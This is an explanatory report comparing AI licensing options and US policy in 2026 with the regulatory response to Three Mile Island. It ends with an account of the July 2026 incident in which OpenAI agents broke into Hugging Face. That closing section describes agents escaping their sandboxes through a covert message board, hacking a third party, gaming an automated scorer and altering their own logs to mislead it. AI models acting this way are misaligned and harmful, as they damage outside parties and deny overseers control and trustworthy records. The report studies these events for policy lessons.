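# How an AI licensing regime might respond to a first serious AI incident

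## What a licensing regime is and what rules exist in December 2026

Under an AI licensing regime, a developer, a model's release or a training run needs official permission, which the licensing authority can refuse, make conditional or revoke. Governments have long licensed nuclear reactors, airliners and medicines. Proposals to license AI mostly concern frontier models, the most capable general-purpose models of their time, which in the United States come chiefly from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. Regulators in older licensed industries have long faced the question of how to respond to a technology's first serious accident. The question became pressing for AI in July 2026, when OpenAI's agents (AI systems that carry out tasks on their own) broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. The United States had no AI licensing law then and still has none. It does have a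 presidential order and a recent practice of holding new models back, and people disagree about whether the two amount to licensing in practice.

### What a licence does

Under a licensing regime, an activity is unlawful until an authority permits it. The applicant has to make the case that the activity is safe, and the authority can require a stronger case before agreeing. Most software companies, by contrast, can release a product without permission and face lawsuits or fines afterwards if it causes harm. A licence usually comes with conditions, such as a minimum number of trained operators on every shift at a reactor, and inspectors check that the holder meets them. If the holder breaks them, or something goes wrong, the authority can suspend or withdraw the licence. Many regulators can also issue emergency orders, which take effect immediately, before the usual hearing or consultation.

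A well-drafted licensing law also protects the companies it regulates. It requires the authority to publish its standards, decide promptly and give reasons for a refusal, and it lets a court review the decision. These duties matter more after an accident, because a company whose licence is suspended needs to know what it must fix.

It also matters whether a licence covers the developer, a model's release or a training run. An authority that licenses the developer, much as aviation regulators certify an airline, examines the company's security, staff and procedures. Suspending that licence stops all of the company's work, including work on models unrelated to the accident. Licensing a release is closer to approving a medicine. The authority tests a finished model and can later withdraw it without stopping the company's other work. But a release licence doesn't control what happens inside the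 company before release, and the Hugging Face break-in began during a test, not during customer use. A licence for a training run resembles a construction permit. Officials have no model to examine yet, so they have to judge the developer's plans: how much computing power it will use, how it will guard the resulting model, and what it will do if the model is more capable than expected. Requiring permission at this stage can prevent a dangerous model from being built, but officials have less evidence to go on than with the other two kinds of licence.

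### Four ways to respond

Suppose a company's model, working as an agent for a customer, breaks into a hospital's network and locks its records without being asked to. The regulator could declare a pause, meaning a temporary halt to new licences, releases or training runs. For example, it might stop approving new models from any company until investigators know why the agent did it.

Alternatively, a capability-specific rule could restrict one ability or use without restricting the rest of the system. For example, developers would have to block their models from breaking into networks for everyone except vetted security firms, but the same models could still draft letters and write code.

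A retroactive requirement is a new safety requirement for systems already approved or in use. Nuclear regulators call it a backfit. For example, an AI regulator might give developers ninety days to add a monitor to every model on the market that halts an agent as soon as it goes outside the systems its user authorised.

The regulator could also let the industry police itself. The leading developers might agree on a standard for containing agents, inspect one another's laboratories and publicly expel any company that failed to meet the standard.

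These responses burden different people. A pause hurts the developer with a model ready to launch, who may have had no part in the accident, and on its own does nothing about the model that locked the records, which has already been released. A retroactive requirement does apply to models in use, at least hosted ones, which users access through the developer's servers. It has very little effect on open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download, because nobody can recall the copies. A capability-specific rule works only as well as developers can separate the dangerous ability from related useful ones. Self-policing can start without a new statute, but it depends on competitors being willing to punish each other.

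A regulator would probably combine these. It might pause approvals for two months, write the monitoring requirement during that time, and release each developer from the pause once its existing models comply. Compliance would then be the exit condition, the stated test that ends a pause.

### What counts as serious, and as first

A serious incident is an event in which an AI system causes or nearly causes grave harm, or escapes its developer's control, so that the rules themselves come into question. A chatbot's wrong advice about a drug dose might kill someone and still not meet this definition, because a court could handle the case under ordinary liability law without anybody reconsidering how frontier models reach the market. An agent's escape from its test environment may be more serious for a regulator, even if it does little damage, because everyone had assumed that the containment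 worked.

"First" is the harder word to apply. Near misses and smaller harms always come earlier, so which incident counts as first depends on the threshold chosen. By 10 September 2026, CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* carried a video about an Anthropic hacking incident billed as "the fourth of its kind". People who count such cases will say that the first serious AI incident has already happened, while those who reserve the phrase for mass casualties or enormous losses will say that it is still to come.

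The definition of a "first" incident matters because a regulator waiting for an unmistakable accident will be tempted to classify each near miss as minor, even though near misses offer lessons with the least harm. It seems most useful to define the first incident as the first event after which a country's authorities treat their existing rules as open to change. Different countries can then have different first incidents.

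### Executive Order 14409

The US federal position starts from *Executive Order 14409* (Federal Register, 2026), which President Trump signed on 2 June 2026. It sets up a voluntary review. The National Security Agency (NSA), the country's signals intelligence service, assesses the hacking abilities of AI models against a classified benchmark, and its director decides which models count as "covered frontier models". A developer can ask whether its model is covered. If it is, the developer can give the government access for up to 30 days, and they jointly choose the "trusted partners" who will get the model early.

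The order's 30 days run before a model's release to "other trusted partners", although people usually describe them as a review before public release. No clause fixes when the public gets the model. J. Benton Heath argues in Just Security's *AI 'Regulation' in the Chokepoint State* that the trusted-partner stage could therefore last indefinitely, and that the government and a developer might never agree to release a model broadly. Heath also cites press reports that the original plan was for 90 days and that cutting this to 30 was critical in softening industry's scepticism.

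The order has two large gaps in how it deals with accidents. Its threshold covers only cyber capabilities, so a model that could help someone make a pathogen gets no review unless it is also good at hacking. The review also takes place entirely before general release, and the order contains no procedure for inspecting a model in use, suspending it, or deciding what to do with it after something goes wrong. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a briefing for members of Congress, also notes that major developers may decline to take part, that the criteria for covered models may be too narrow, and that the review may be too short to find the risks. The order relies on existing budgets, which leaves it unclear who pays for some of the work.

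Under section 3(c) of the order, nothing in the section authorises "a mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement" for new AI models. A White House official later cited the order as a bar on any such requirement, but its wording is narrower. Section 3 creates no licensing power, but officials can still use powers they hold under other laws, which section 5 expressly preserves. Section 3(c) therefore did not prohibit the Commerce Department from using export controls ten days later to force Anthropic's two most advanced models off the market, though doing so may have gone against the spirit of the order.

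### GPT-5.6 and the unpublished framework

The same month, according to Quartz (2026), the White House's cyber director and science and technology policy offices asked OpenAI to stagger the release of its new model, GPT-5.6, so that the government could test the model's security first. OpenAI had planned an open launch. On 26 June it instead opened a limited preview to about 20 partners, and its chief executive, Sam Altman, told employees that the government was approving access one customer at a time.

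OpenAI complied but objected. Its launch announcement, *Previewing GPT‑5.6 Sol*, said that such a process should not become "the long-term default" because it keeps the best tools from users and cyber defenders, and that OpenAI was going along with it because this looked like the quickest way to a broad release. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the Commerce Department body that tests AI models, then ran further tests while OpenAI kept technical experts in Washington to answer questions. In Axios' *Scoop* (2026), which covered the lifting of the restrictions, a source called the outcome a "green light". OpenAI set the public launch for 9 July, thirteen days after the preview began.

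All this happened before the government had finished the framework that the order called for. Officials completed it at the end of July, but the White House has not published it. Most of what is publicly known about it comes from Axios' *Scoop* (2026), which draws on people briefed about White House meetings. The framework covers closed-source models with state-of-the-art capabilities and national security risks, but doesn't clearly define either phrase. It excludes open models. During the 30 days, it limits which employees can use the model and calls for high-security storage and detailed access logs. Officials from various parts of the administration share the review, and no single office is in charge. That may be tolerable for a planned launch, but it looks much worse for an emergency.

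The secrecy has led to a lawsuit. *The White House says its AI framework is done* (Constantin, 2026) reported in early August that the benchmarks and thresholds were classified but the framework was not. Protect Democracy, a nonprofit, requested the text under the Freedom of Information Act, then sued for it on 1 September (Allen, 2026, *Uncovering the Trump administration's secret rules for AI model release*). On 30 October the government refused to release anything. Its index of withheld documents lists 30 records totaling 60 pages, including the seven-page framework itself (Bot Mutiny, 2026, *White House Withholds All 30 AI Framework Records*). One of the government's grounds for withholding them is that disclosure could gravely damage national security, which is hard to reconcile with the August report that the framework was unclassified. The government cited a draft executive order from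 24 May as the framework's legal basis, and withheld that too.

Secrecy also weakens the framework because companies that were not briefed may stay out, knowing too little about what they would be joining. Semafor's *White House's AI framework close-hold fuels industry concerns* (2026) reported this industry worry the day after the briefing.

### Whether this is licensing

De facto licensing is government control over releases that works like licensing without being called that in law. Commentators who agree on little else have described the events of June this way. *What Should Be Done* (2026), a post from the Foundation for American Innovation, a right-leaning think tank, called the order an involuntary preapproval regime on the day of the GPT-5.6 preview. *The US now has a de facto model licensing system* (Lee, 2026) argues that Anthropic's withdrawal left open whether the government was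 singling out one company, and that the treatment of OpenAI showed it was not.

*The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*, from the left-leaning Center for American Progress, makes the fullest argument that a licensing regime already exists in practice. It concedes that no single step created one, but argues that, through the combined steps, the government now sets the standards a model must meet, decides who gets it early and influences when everyone else does. It doubts that compliance is really voluntary, because OpenAI received its request two weeks after seeing what happened to Anthropic and so would have felt pressure to comply without an explicit threat.

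The White House rejects the description. "No such permission is required or granted," an official told Axios, adding that companies alone decide the timing and scope of releases. The Congressional Research Service likewise says the order falls short of formal licensing, and Olaizola Rosenblat (2026), in *Trump Drew the Right Map for AI Oversight*, criticizes it for setting up the structure of a regulatory regime without making it mandatory. Heath argues in Just Security that a compulsory permit scheme would need a statute, that the order invokes none, and that courts would quickly block an attempt to run such a scheme without one. OpenAI presented its own delay as cooperation.

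No developer is publicly known to have received a request like OpenAI's and launched anyway, so it is unclear what would happen to one that did. If nothing would happen, the White House is right. The Anthropic case suggests there would be consequences, but it is weak evidence on this point because the framework did not exist yet and Anthropic was not refusing to join it. Even the Center for American Progress concedes that the action against Anthropic may have been legitimate.

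Bot Mutiny reports that 28 of the withheld records are messages to AI companies naming the partners cleared for early access to a covered model. The latest is dated 17 September, ten weeks after the planned public launch of GPT-5.6, so customers were cleared more than once. But the order's voluntary procedure provides for exactly this kind of clearance, and a sceptic can fairly read the messages as part of that procedure.

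On balance, the US system counts as licensing for the leading closed models, but only at the moment of release. It lacks most of the other parts of a licence: published standards, conditions that bind after release, inspection, a procedure for suspension, and a clear route of appeal. Regulators use these parts after an accident. Without them, officials who want to act against a model already in use have to rely on other powers, as the Commerce Department did with export controls.

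### State and European law

Three states have passed their own laws. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires large frontier developers to publish their safety frameworks and report critical safety incidents, and it protects employees who raise concerns. New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, imposes similar duties on developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue. Illinois's SB 315 also takes effect at the start of 2027 and adds annual independent audits from 2028. None of these laws requires official approval before a release or creates a licence that a state agency could suspend. A state attorney general who wanted to stop a model would have to go to court, probably under older consumer-protection law.

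The European Union's AI Act goes further, though it does not require a licence for frontier models either. A developer can put such a model on the European market without prior approval if it meets duties to assess and reduce serious risks and to report serious incidents. Since August 2026, the European Commission, the EU's executive, has been able to demand that a developer restrict, withdraw or recall a general-purpose model, and to fine developers that do not comply. As of December 2026, the US government has no AI law that lets it order a model off the market, and it has to rely on export law unless Congress passes one of the bills now before it.

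## What the US nuclear regulator did after Three Mile Island

In 1979 the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), which licenses civilian reactors, had most of the powers that American officials lack over AI models today. It could refuse a licence, send inspectors, change the rules for plants already running and order any of them to shut down. Its conduct after the country's worst commercial reactor accident is therefore a fair guide to what a regulator does when the law isn't the main obstacle. Much of this account comes from *Three Mile Island* (Walker, 2004), a history that the NRC sponsored. Walker worked for the agency but had full control of the book's conclusions, many of which are unflattering to the NRC.

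### The accident and the first orders

At about 4 a.m. on 28 March 1979, a minor fault cut off the water supply to the steam generators of Unit 2 at Three Mile Island, a Pennsylvania plant run by Metropolitan Edison. A relief valve opened to let off pressure, as it should have, but then stuck open, letting cooling water drain away. No instrument showed the operators directly whether the valve was open or how much water covered the core. Because of a misleading gauge, they believed the system held too much water and cut back the emergency cooling. The core overheated and large parts of it melted, although nobody established this until years later. The containment building held. Federal experts estimated that the highest dose anyone outside the plant could have received was under 100 millirems, and they expected about one additional cancer death among people living within fifty miles.

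The first demand for a general shutdown came the next day, when William Lochstet, secretary of a Pennsylvania group called the Environmental Coalition on Nuclear Power, petitioned the NRC to suspend the licence of every pressurized-water reactor. This was the most common type in the US and the type that had failed, and the petition listed more than forty of them. NRC rules required each plant to have emergency cooling that would keep the fuel from melting even if the largest pipe in the system broke in two. Lochstet argued that because a much smaller fault had melted fuel at Three Mile Island, the analyses behind all the licences were wrong and the licences had no valid basis.

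The NRC took almost eight months to acknowledge the petition. On 23 November, Denton (1979) replied for the agency's reactor office in *Suspension of All Operating Licenses (Generic Letter 79-64)* that a decision would follow "within a reasonable time". The NRC never ordered the general shutdown that Lochstet wanted.

Lochstet was right about the melting, although the NRC estimated a few days after the accident that any melting had been insignificant. The argument that one melted core made forty licences invalid was weaker. The core lost cooling because the operators had turned the cooling system down, not because a small leak had overwhelmed it. The accident discredited the assumption that operators would understand what was happening, which was a clearer reason to improve training and instruments at every plant than to close every plant.

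On 1 April, the fifth day of the accident, the NRC sent a bulletin to the owners of other reactors built by Babcock & Wilcox, the manufacturer of the damaged unit. Within two weeks it had sent similar bulletins to the owners of every other type of reactor. The bulletins retroactively required owners to review the accident and change their operators' instructions. For instance, operators must not switch off automatic safety systems on the basis of a single gauge.

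The NRC then went further with the Babcock & Wilcox design, which gave operators less time than other designs to react when the water supply to the steam generators failed. At the end of April, the owners of the seven other working reactors of this make, excluding Three Mile Island's Unit 1, agreed to shut them down, some immediately and others in turn. NRC orders in May made the agreements binding and listed what each plant had to do before restarting: make its backup water supply more reliable, add an automatic shutdown for the fault that had started the accident, write new procedures for small leaks and retrain operators on a simulator. The NRC had cleared all seven to restart by mid-July. These orders were the closest thing in 1979 to a capability-specific rule for AI, because they restricted the one design that the evidence pointed to and let the others run, although a reactor doesn't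 have separable capabilities as an AI model does.

The NRC treated Three Mile Island's two reactors differently. Unit 1, the same make as Unit 2, was undamaged and had been shut for refuelling when the accident happened. *Incident Chronology at TMI from NRC*, by the local campaign group Three Mile Island Alert, records that the NRC ordered Unit 1 on 2 July to stay shut indefinitely, and on 9 August set up a board to hold hearings on whether it could run safely. It did not run again until October 1985. Other plants of the same make were running again within weeks, so the design can't explain the delay. Most of the issues before the board concerned General Public Utilities, Metropolitan Edison's parent company, and it takes far longer to settle whether a company is fit to hold a licence than whether it has installed an automatic shutdown. The NRC did not suspend the authority to operate the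 wrecked Unit 2 until 20 July, when the suspension was a formality, according to the date given in *Nuclear power plant operating experience*, an annual report for 1979.

### The halt to new licences

A reactor needed permission twice. A utility first applied for a construction permit, which it could get before it had finished the design, and after building the plant it applied for a licence to load fuel and operate (Walker and Wellock, 2010, *A Short History of Nuclear Regulation, 1946–2009*). In a speech after the accident, an NRC official counted 70 reactors licensed to operate and another 92 with construction permits. The agency was already reviewing 37 of those 92 for an operating licence. The owners of those 37 stood to lose from a licensing halt because they had spent most of the money and couldn't earn anything back until the NRC acted.

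The halt seems to have begun as an informal practice, which the commissioners made formal only in the autumn. On 4 May, someone wrote to the NRC's chairman, Joseph Hendrie, to request a moratorium on licensing one plant. The NRC replied that it would issue no new reactor licences until it had finished evaluating the accident. This was a poor condition for ending the halt, because the agency was running several evaluations at once and had not said which of them counted or what result would let licensing restart.

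On 7 December 1979 President Carter backed what the NRC was by then calling a licensing "pause" and urged the agency to end it within six months. According to Walker, the staff who advised him expected 38 new plants to be ready by the end of 1982 and, after a summer of rising oil prices and anxiety about petrol, did not want them standing idle. They also feared that Edward Kennedy or Jerry Brown, both possible rivals for the 1980 Democratic nomination, would take up the antinuclear cause. Carter called nuclear power a "last resort" and in the same statement ruled out a lengthy moratorium.

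The NRC now also faced pressure against the moratorium. It received a letter dated 19 December asking it to reconsider, and replied that it was trying to avoid delays. Its standing panel of outside safety experts, the Advisory Committee on Reactor Safeguards, had written two letters on 11 December, listed in the NRC's *ACRS 1979 Letter Reports*. One commented on the pause, and the other dealt with letting a finished reactor, Sequoyah 1 in Tennessee, run temporarily at low power.

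The NRC resumed licensing by first allowing reactors to run only at low power. On 29 February 1980 it licensed Sequoyah 1 to load fuel and run tests at up to 5 per cent of its capacity. Running at that level gives the crew practice, and a mistake does less damage because the reactor builds up far less radioactive material and heat than at full power. The NRC issued the first full-power licence since the accident to North Anna 2 in Virginia on 21 August, and Sequoyah 1 received one in September.

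The pause lasted 338 days (about eleven months) from the accident to the first low-power licence, or 512 days (just under seventeen months) to the first full-power one. Counting from the commissioners' formal decision in autumn 1979 shortens these to roughly four and ten months, which is one reason why quoted lengths can differ so much. For a utility with a finished plant, the seventeen-month figure is the right one, since a reactor on test at 5 per cent power sells almost no electricity. If the pause ended with the first full-power licence, the NRC missed Carter's deadline by about eleven weeks.

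### The Kemeny Commission and the Rogovin inquiry

Carter announced an independent inquiry on 5 April 1979, eight days after the accident, and appointed it on 11 April. The President's Commission on the Accident at Three Mile Island is usually called the Kemeny Commission after its chairman, John Kemeny, a mathematician and president of Dartmouth College. The White House excluded anyone known to hold strong views for or against nuclear power. The twelve members included a former head of Texas Instruments, a journalism teacher, a sociologist, a professor of nuclear engineering, a trade union leader, a woman who lived near the plant, and the governor of Arizona, Bruce Babbitt. Kemeny (1979), in *An extremely small malfunction ... and then something terrible happened*, called the commission one of the most diverse groups he had worked with.

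The commission had six months from its first meeting in late April to report. Congress gave it the power to summon witnesses and hear them under oath, and its staff took more than 150 depositions. The commission had no power over any reactor. It delivered its report to Carter on time, on 30 October.

The NRC meanwhile ran several investigations of its own. Its enforcement office investigated from 20 April to July, blamed the accident largely on the operators, and charged Metropolitan Edison with 148 violations. In October the agency fined the company a record $155,000, which would have been $725,000 without a legal cap. A second NRC group, under Roger Mattson, drew up the changes that other plants needed most urgently. In its final report in October, the group disagreed with the enforcement office and concluded that everyone in the industry had paid too little attention to the people who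 ran the machines.

Six weeks after the accident, the commissioners still had not chosen anyone to lead the agency's most ambitious study, a delay that one of them, Victor Gilinsky, called "little short of scandalous". In June they picked Mitchell Rogovin, a Washington lawyer who had sued Nixon's re-election committee and had represented the CIA before congressional investigators. His staff of more than fifty NRC professionals and twenty-five outside lawyers and consultants took about 270 depositions and spent $3 million, against an original estimate of $450,000. They reported on 24 January 1980, twelve weeks after the Kemeny Commission.

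The President's Commission concluded that preventing another accident as serious would take fundamental changes at the NRC, above all in its attitudes. Rogovin's later inquiry, which the NRC paid for and largely staffed, was no gentler. His team described the agency as "not so much badly managed as it is not managed at all", and found it incapable, as then organised, of protecting the public from the risks of nuclear power.

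The Kemeny commissioners accepted that the operators' errors had turned a small fault into a severe accident, but they traced those errors to shallow training and to a control room where dozens of alarms sounded at once with nothing to show which mattered. They held the company, its parent, the manufacturer and the NRC jointly responsible for the training. They also found that the same accident had nearly happened in 1977 at Davis-Besse, another Babcock & Wilcox reactor, in Ohio. A relief valve there had let coolant escape in the same way, but an operator closed a second valve in time. The same year, the engineer Carlyle Michelson drafted a report on how the water level could mislead a crew during such a leak. The manufacturer and the NRC knew of the incident and had copies of the draft, but neither warned the other plants effectively.

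This is the most damaging finding in either inquiry, because the NRC could have sent a warning letter before the accident with almost no effort, using information it already had. It did not send its letters until April 1979, the month after the accident.

Critics complained that Rogovin's $3 million inquiry added little to Kemeny's, and the two did overlap heavily. Their agreement still has some value because they were separately staffed, and particularly because Rogovin reported to the NRC, the body he condemned. Rogovin found no direct evidence that Metropolitan Edison had deliberately hidden the gravity of the accident on the first day, but two of the five NRC commissioners and Morris Udall, the chairman of the responsible House committee, remained unconvinced.

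The candour hurt the agency's public standing. In an April 1979 poll of people near the plant, 69 per cent approved of how the government had managed the accident. In a March 1980 survey, only 32 per cent did. Walker attributes the fall to the two reports, the published transcripts of the commissioners' confused meetings during the crisis, and continuing fear about radiation and the plant's future.

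### How the commissioners split over a moratorium

The Kemeny Commission considered calling for a moratorium on new construction permits, but the proposal narrowly failed to win a majority. The members agreed instead that the NRC should check three things before granting each new permit or licence: whether the plant needed the safety improvements they recommended, whether the company was competent to run it, and whether the state and local authorities had an approved emergency plan.

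Some commissioners evidently had views that the shared report left out. The U.S. Congress record of a hearing with eight of them lists a joint supplementary view by six of the twelve commissioners, and separate views by Babbitt and Kemeny. Ralph Nader, the consumer campaigner, said the report had "no teeth".

The narrow vote mattered less than it seemed to at the time, because the NRC was already withholding licences and kept doing so for months after the commission declined to recommend a moratorium. A recommendation would have given the halt more political weight, and perhaps a clearer test for ending it. But the commission did not think it had a mandate to judge whether the country should have nuclear power at all, and recommending a moratorium on construction would have come close to doing so.

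### What changed at the NRC and what Washington refused

The Kemeny Commission made 44 recommendations, and the White House staff and the agencies concerned fully endorsed 38. The most prominent one they rejected was to replace the regulator's five-member commission with a single administrator. Rogovin's team also wanted this change, and both groups had seen five commissioners with equal authority struggle to manage an emergency. Carter's advisers replied that a single administrator would make safety decisions more political and would lose the benefit of several people arguing in the open. They added that no key member of Congress supported the idea, which may have decided the matter.

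Carter chose a compromise. He made another commissioner, John Ahearne, interim chairman in place of Hendrie, who stayed on as a commissioner. He then sent Congress a reorganisation plan, which took effect in 1980. The five commissioners continued to make policy together, but the chairman gained stronger executive powers and could act for all of them in an emergency. The plan addressed the inquiries' most concrete complaint but kept the commission structure they disliked.

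The NRC made other changes without needing permission. It installed a direct telephone line from every operating plant to its headquarters, because officials had struggled to reach the control room during the accident. It stationed a full-time inspector at every operating plant, extending a scheme begun in 1977. It opened an office to collect fault reports from all the plants and share the lessons, so that other plants would learn of the next incident like the one at Davis-Besse. It also made the examinations for senior operators stricter, and over 1980 it combined the new requirements for existing plants into a single programme, the TMI Action Plan.

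Emergency planning was harder because the NRC needed state and local governments to cooperate. If it refused to license a plant without a state evacuation plan, a hostile governor could block the plant by declining to write one. The obvious remedy was to let the NRC write the plan itself, but the Senate narrowly rejected this three times in July 1979 as an intrusion on the states. In August 1980 the NRC decided anyway to approve no new operating licence without a satisfactory plan. It knew this in effect gave state and local officials a veto, but said it trusted them to help.

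### Whether the accident ended reactor building

The American nuclear industry was already in decline before the accident at Three Mile Island, which is often said to have killed it. Utilities ordered about forty reactors in 1973 but only thirteen from 1975 to 1978, and they had cancelled about forty before the accident. Walker also dates the slump from the mid-1970s and describes the accident as deepening it.

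Construction also continued after the accident. Most of the plants being built in 1979 already had their permits, and many utilities finished them, so the number of working reactors rose from about 70 at the time of the accident to 112 in 1990. But Walker counts 28 cancellations by early 1985, including some plants that were nearly complete, and attributes them to weak demand for electricity, high interest rates, cost overruns, delays, protests and bad workmanship. The NRC's new requirements also contributed by adding significantly to costs, though nobody has a clean way to separate their effect from that of the other causes.

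The Three Mile Island accident probably turned a slump from which the nuclear industry might have recovered into one that lasted a generation. Utilities had almost stopped ordering reactors by 1978, but one could still have placed an order. After the accident, one industry leader remarked, an executive would do so only if he "wanted to be certified or committed". The NRC did not authorise another new power reactor until February 2012. The seventeen-month licensing pause can explain very little of this, because it delayed plants that were nearly finished and did not affect customers who had already stopped ordering.

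### The order in which the four responses came

The accident led to all four of the responses open to a regulator, and they overlapped. The agency first imposed retroactive requirements, through the bulletins of 1 April 1979, and then restricted a single design at the end of that month. It announced a general pause in its answer to the letter of 4 May and made the pause formal policy in the autumn. Self-policing came last. Utility executives formed a committee within two weeks of the accident, but the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations, which they created to inspect one another's plants, did not open until January 1980.

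The order of these steps depended a good deal on what each one required. Issuing a bulletin took a few engineers who understood the stuck valve. Shutting the Babcock & Wilcox plants took a technical case against one design, and went faster because the owners consented. A licensing pause requires almost no knowledge and can start by default, because officials need only stop signing licences. Deciding when to resume was the hard part, as the winter of 1979 showed. To set up the institute, rival companies had to agree on money, staff and standards. Retroactive requirements were the last to be completed. The NRC could tell operators within days not to trust one gauge, but plants were still installing equipment under the Action Plan years after licensing had resumed.

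## What followed the July 2026 break-in at Hugging Face

OpenAI made most of the decisions about what happened after its agents broke into Hugging Face, whereas after Three Mile Island a regulator with the power to close reactors made them. In *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), OpenAI called the break-in a "warning shot". By early December OpenAI had halted training twice and cancelled a model, outside researchers had investigated, and California had sued. No federal agency is publicly known to have penalised the company.

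### Ten weeks from the first note to the disclosure

OpenAI was testing how well several of its models could attack software, so it ran them as agents with fewer safeguards than its customers' versions have. It put them in sandboxes, isolated computing environments that were supposed to have no route to the internet or to one another. The agents could still reach an internal service for downloading software packages, and they used it first to exchange messages and then to get out of the sandboxes.

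This had started weeks earlier, in training. On 12 May an agent that lacked a file for its task left a note on the service asking others to upload it, and other agents found the note and began leaving their own. By 26 May some had reached the internet through the service, and an internal team noticed signs of this around then. On 26 June agents took administrator control of the service, and a monitoring tool raised an alert the next day. According to OpenAI's technical report, the staff who responded traced the activity to the hacking test and saw that agents were using the service as a message board. They advised that the run did not need to be stopped.

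The agents' traffic knocked the service out on 4 July. OpenAI opened a security incident on 5 July, rebuilt the service without the weaknesses it had found, and resumed the tests on 7 July. The next day the agents were back on the internet with a new message board. Between 11 and 13 July they broke into Hugging Face, ran commands on dozens of its servers and copied private code. Hugging Face has said that they accessed five customer datasets, according to Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026).

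Hugging Face disclosed the intrusion on 16 July. OpenAI contacted it the next day as a customer worried about whether its own data were safe. OpenAI did not stop the tests until after another alert on 19 July, and on 20 July its investigators found Hugging Face credentials among files the agents had stored. OpenAI, the company responsible for the attack, told Hugging Face that day and the public on 21 July, five days after Hugging Face's own disclosure.

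The decision on 27 June to let the run continue resembles the failure to heed the 1977 near-accident at Davis-Besse, because people had the relevant facts both times but did not see what they meant. OpenAI accepts that some early signals should have led to an earlier response, and that the leaders who handled the 5 July incident did not grasp the significance of the message board. It had software that monitors a model's written reasoning for signs of misconduct, but did not run it on these tests. The company estimates that its current monitors would have alerted the security team more than a day before the break-in. That estimate is probably optimistic, because OpenAI had already used the incident to improve the monitors' ability to spot this kind of behaviour.

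The timing is also awkward for the federal government, because officials were testing GPT-5.6 for security risks while the more urgent risk was in OpenAI's own test environment, where a version of the same model was among those running. OpenAI opened its limited preview of GPT-5.6, at the White House's request, on the same day in June that agents in its laboratory took control of the download service. The public launch was set for 9 July, the day after the agents got back online.

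### The outside investigation

Other AI executives wanted details from OpenAI at once. Fortune's *AI executives demand OpenAI release more details* (2026) reported on 24 July that OpenAI had promised a technical report but given no date for it. A day later Clement Delangue, Hugging Face's chief executive, said he had met OpenAI's executives and asked them to release the details of the hack for others to study. He also wanted $100 million worth of computing power to build cyber defences, according to ITPro's *Hugging Face CEO calls for ‘radical transparency’ in wake of OpenAI attack*. OpenAI published its technical report on 26 August, five weeks after its first disclosure.

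An outside account appeared the same day. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, had sent two staff to OpenAI's offices with a researcher from Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation. The three spent six days there over three visits between 29 July and 16 August. OpenAI had planned only the first visit, but invited them back twice after they pointed out gaps in the data. They ended up with about 1,300 transcripts of agents' actions and reasoning, plus the contents of the main message board.

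METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) found that roughly 1,200 agents had used the board to exchange more than 70,000 messages and files, and that about 700 of them joined the attack. Many had tasks that were unintentionally impossible to solve. They soon worked out how to produce the expected answers without doing the work, but believed that an automated scorer would read their transcripts and reject answers obtained by cheating. They broke into Hugging Face mainly to look for clues about how the scorer worked. OpenAI's version of the test did not check transcripts for cheating, so the attack could not have improved their scores.

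The agents organised themselves to a surprising degree. One handed out hundreds of assignments. When agents were nearly out of time, others persuaded them to sacrifice their own tasks for experiments. Many recognised that attacking Hugging Face was outside their instructions but joined in anyway, although OpenAI found some that refused.

The most troubling finding for future investigators is that the agents could alter some of the logs, which accident investigators normally treat as evidence of what the machine did. In about 7 per cent of the transcripts that METR examined, agents had made it look as though they had run one command when they had run another. All the cases METR noticed were small trials in which the agents aimed to fool the scorer, with few signs of wanting to deceive people. But METR could not rule out that it had missed subtler tampering.

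A critic can fairly say that an inquiry on the terms METR accepted is independent only as long as the company likes its direction. OpenAI chose the dates under examination, 26 June to 13 July, and agreed seven questions with METR, one of which OpenAI had added. It could redact any non-public information except a general description of the terms. It also commented on drafts, and METR changed some of the structure, emphasis and tone in response. METR took no fee but accepted free use of OpenAI's models, which it valued at about $400,000. METR acknowledges in a footnote that its worry about discouraging companies from inviting outsiders in after future incidents affected its judgement during drafting and redaction.

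METR replies that it stands by its conclusions, and that OpenAI removed nothing important to them except what the text marks. The text gives this some support. OpenAI's own summary lists agents looking up solutions online among the main causes of the incident, whereas METR concluded that the agents were more interested in the scorer than in stolen answers. OpenAI also asked the investigators back twice with more data, which a company wanting only an endorsement is unlikely to have done.

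The history of Three Mile Island suggests that the power to investigate matters more than money and staffing. The NRC had funding and staff, but Rogovin still condemned it. The Kemeny Commission could summon witnesses and follow the evidence back to 1977, while METR could do neither. Its agreement with OpenAI excluded the effectiveness of the company's safeguards, the extent of the breach, OpenAI's own investigation and its planned remedies, and the agreed dates began after the events of May. So nobody from outside examined why staff let the run continue on 27 June, and the public knows about that decision only because OpenAI chose to disclose it.

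METR's report is good evidence of how the agents behaved, though the investigators had far too much text to read and delegated much of the analysis to AI agents that they describe as often unreliable. They used GPT-5.6 Sol, a model that had taken part in the break-in. The report is hardly evidence of how OpenAI behaved, although OpenAI's spokesperson has since cited the publication of independent reports as one of the company's steps to address the problem.

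### What OpenAI stopped, and for how long

By 23 July, OpenAI had shut down the family of internal research models behind most of the attack and locked away their weights, the numerical parameters that make up a model. It later found one more copy running and shut it down on 29 July. It also stopped all training of the main model and of models derived from it.

OpenAI then slowed its other work. *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), published on 18 August, announced that the company had paused reinforcement learning (training in which a model learns from rewards) for two weeks on its latest models intended for release. Its largest planned training run was still on hold. New rules required software to monitor all reinforcement learning and testing in which models at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol used tools. If staff could not show within 30 minutes that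 a serious alert was false, they were expected to pause the activity.

OpenAI estimated that the monitoring required extra computing equal to roughly a fifth of what the monitored models used when running. Experts quoted in Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026) estimated that computing for the investigation alone had cost between $4 million and $15 million. Smaller training runs and work on products for customers continued during the pause.

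OpenAI also delayed its next model, Astra, because early tests suggested it might be dangerously good at hacking. Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) quoted a White House official as saying OpenAI had told the administration of the delay voluntarily. OpenAI said Astra had played no part in the attack on Hugging Face. However, a different model from the same family helped break into OpenAI's own systems on 19 July, according to OpenAI's technical report. GPT-6 Astra went on sale in September, after a delay of weeks rather than months.

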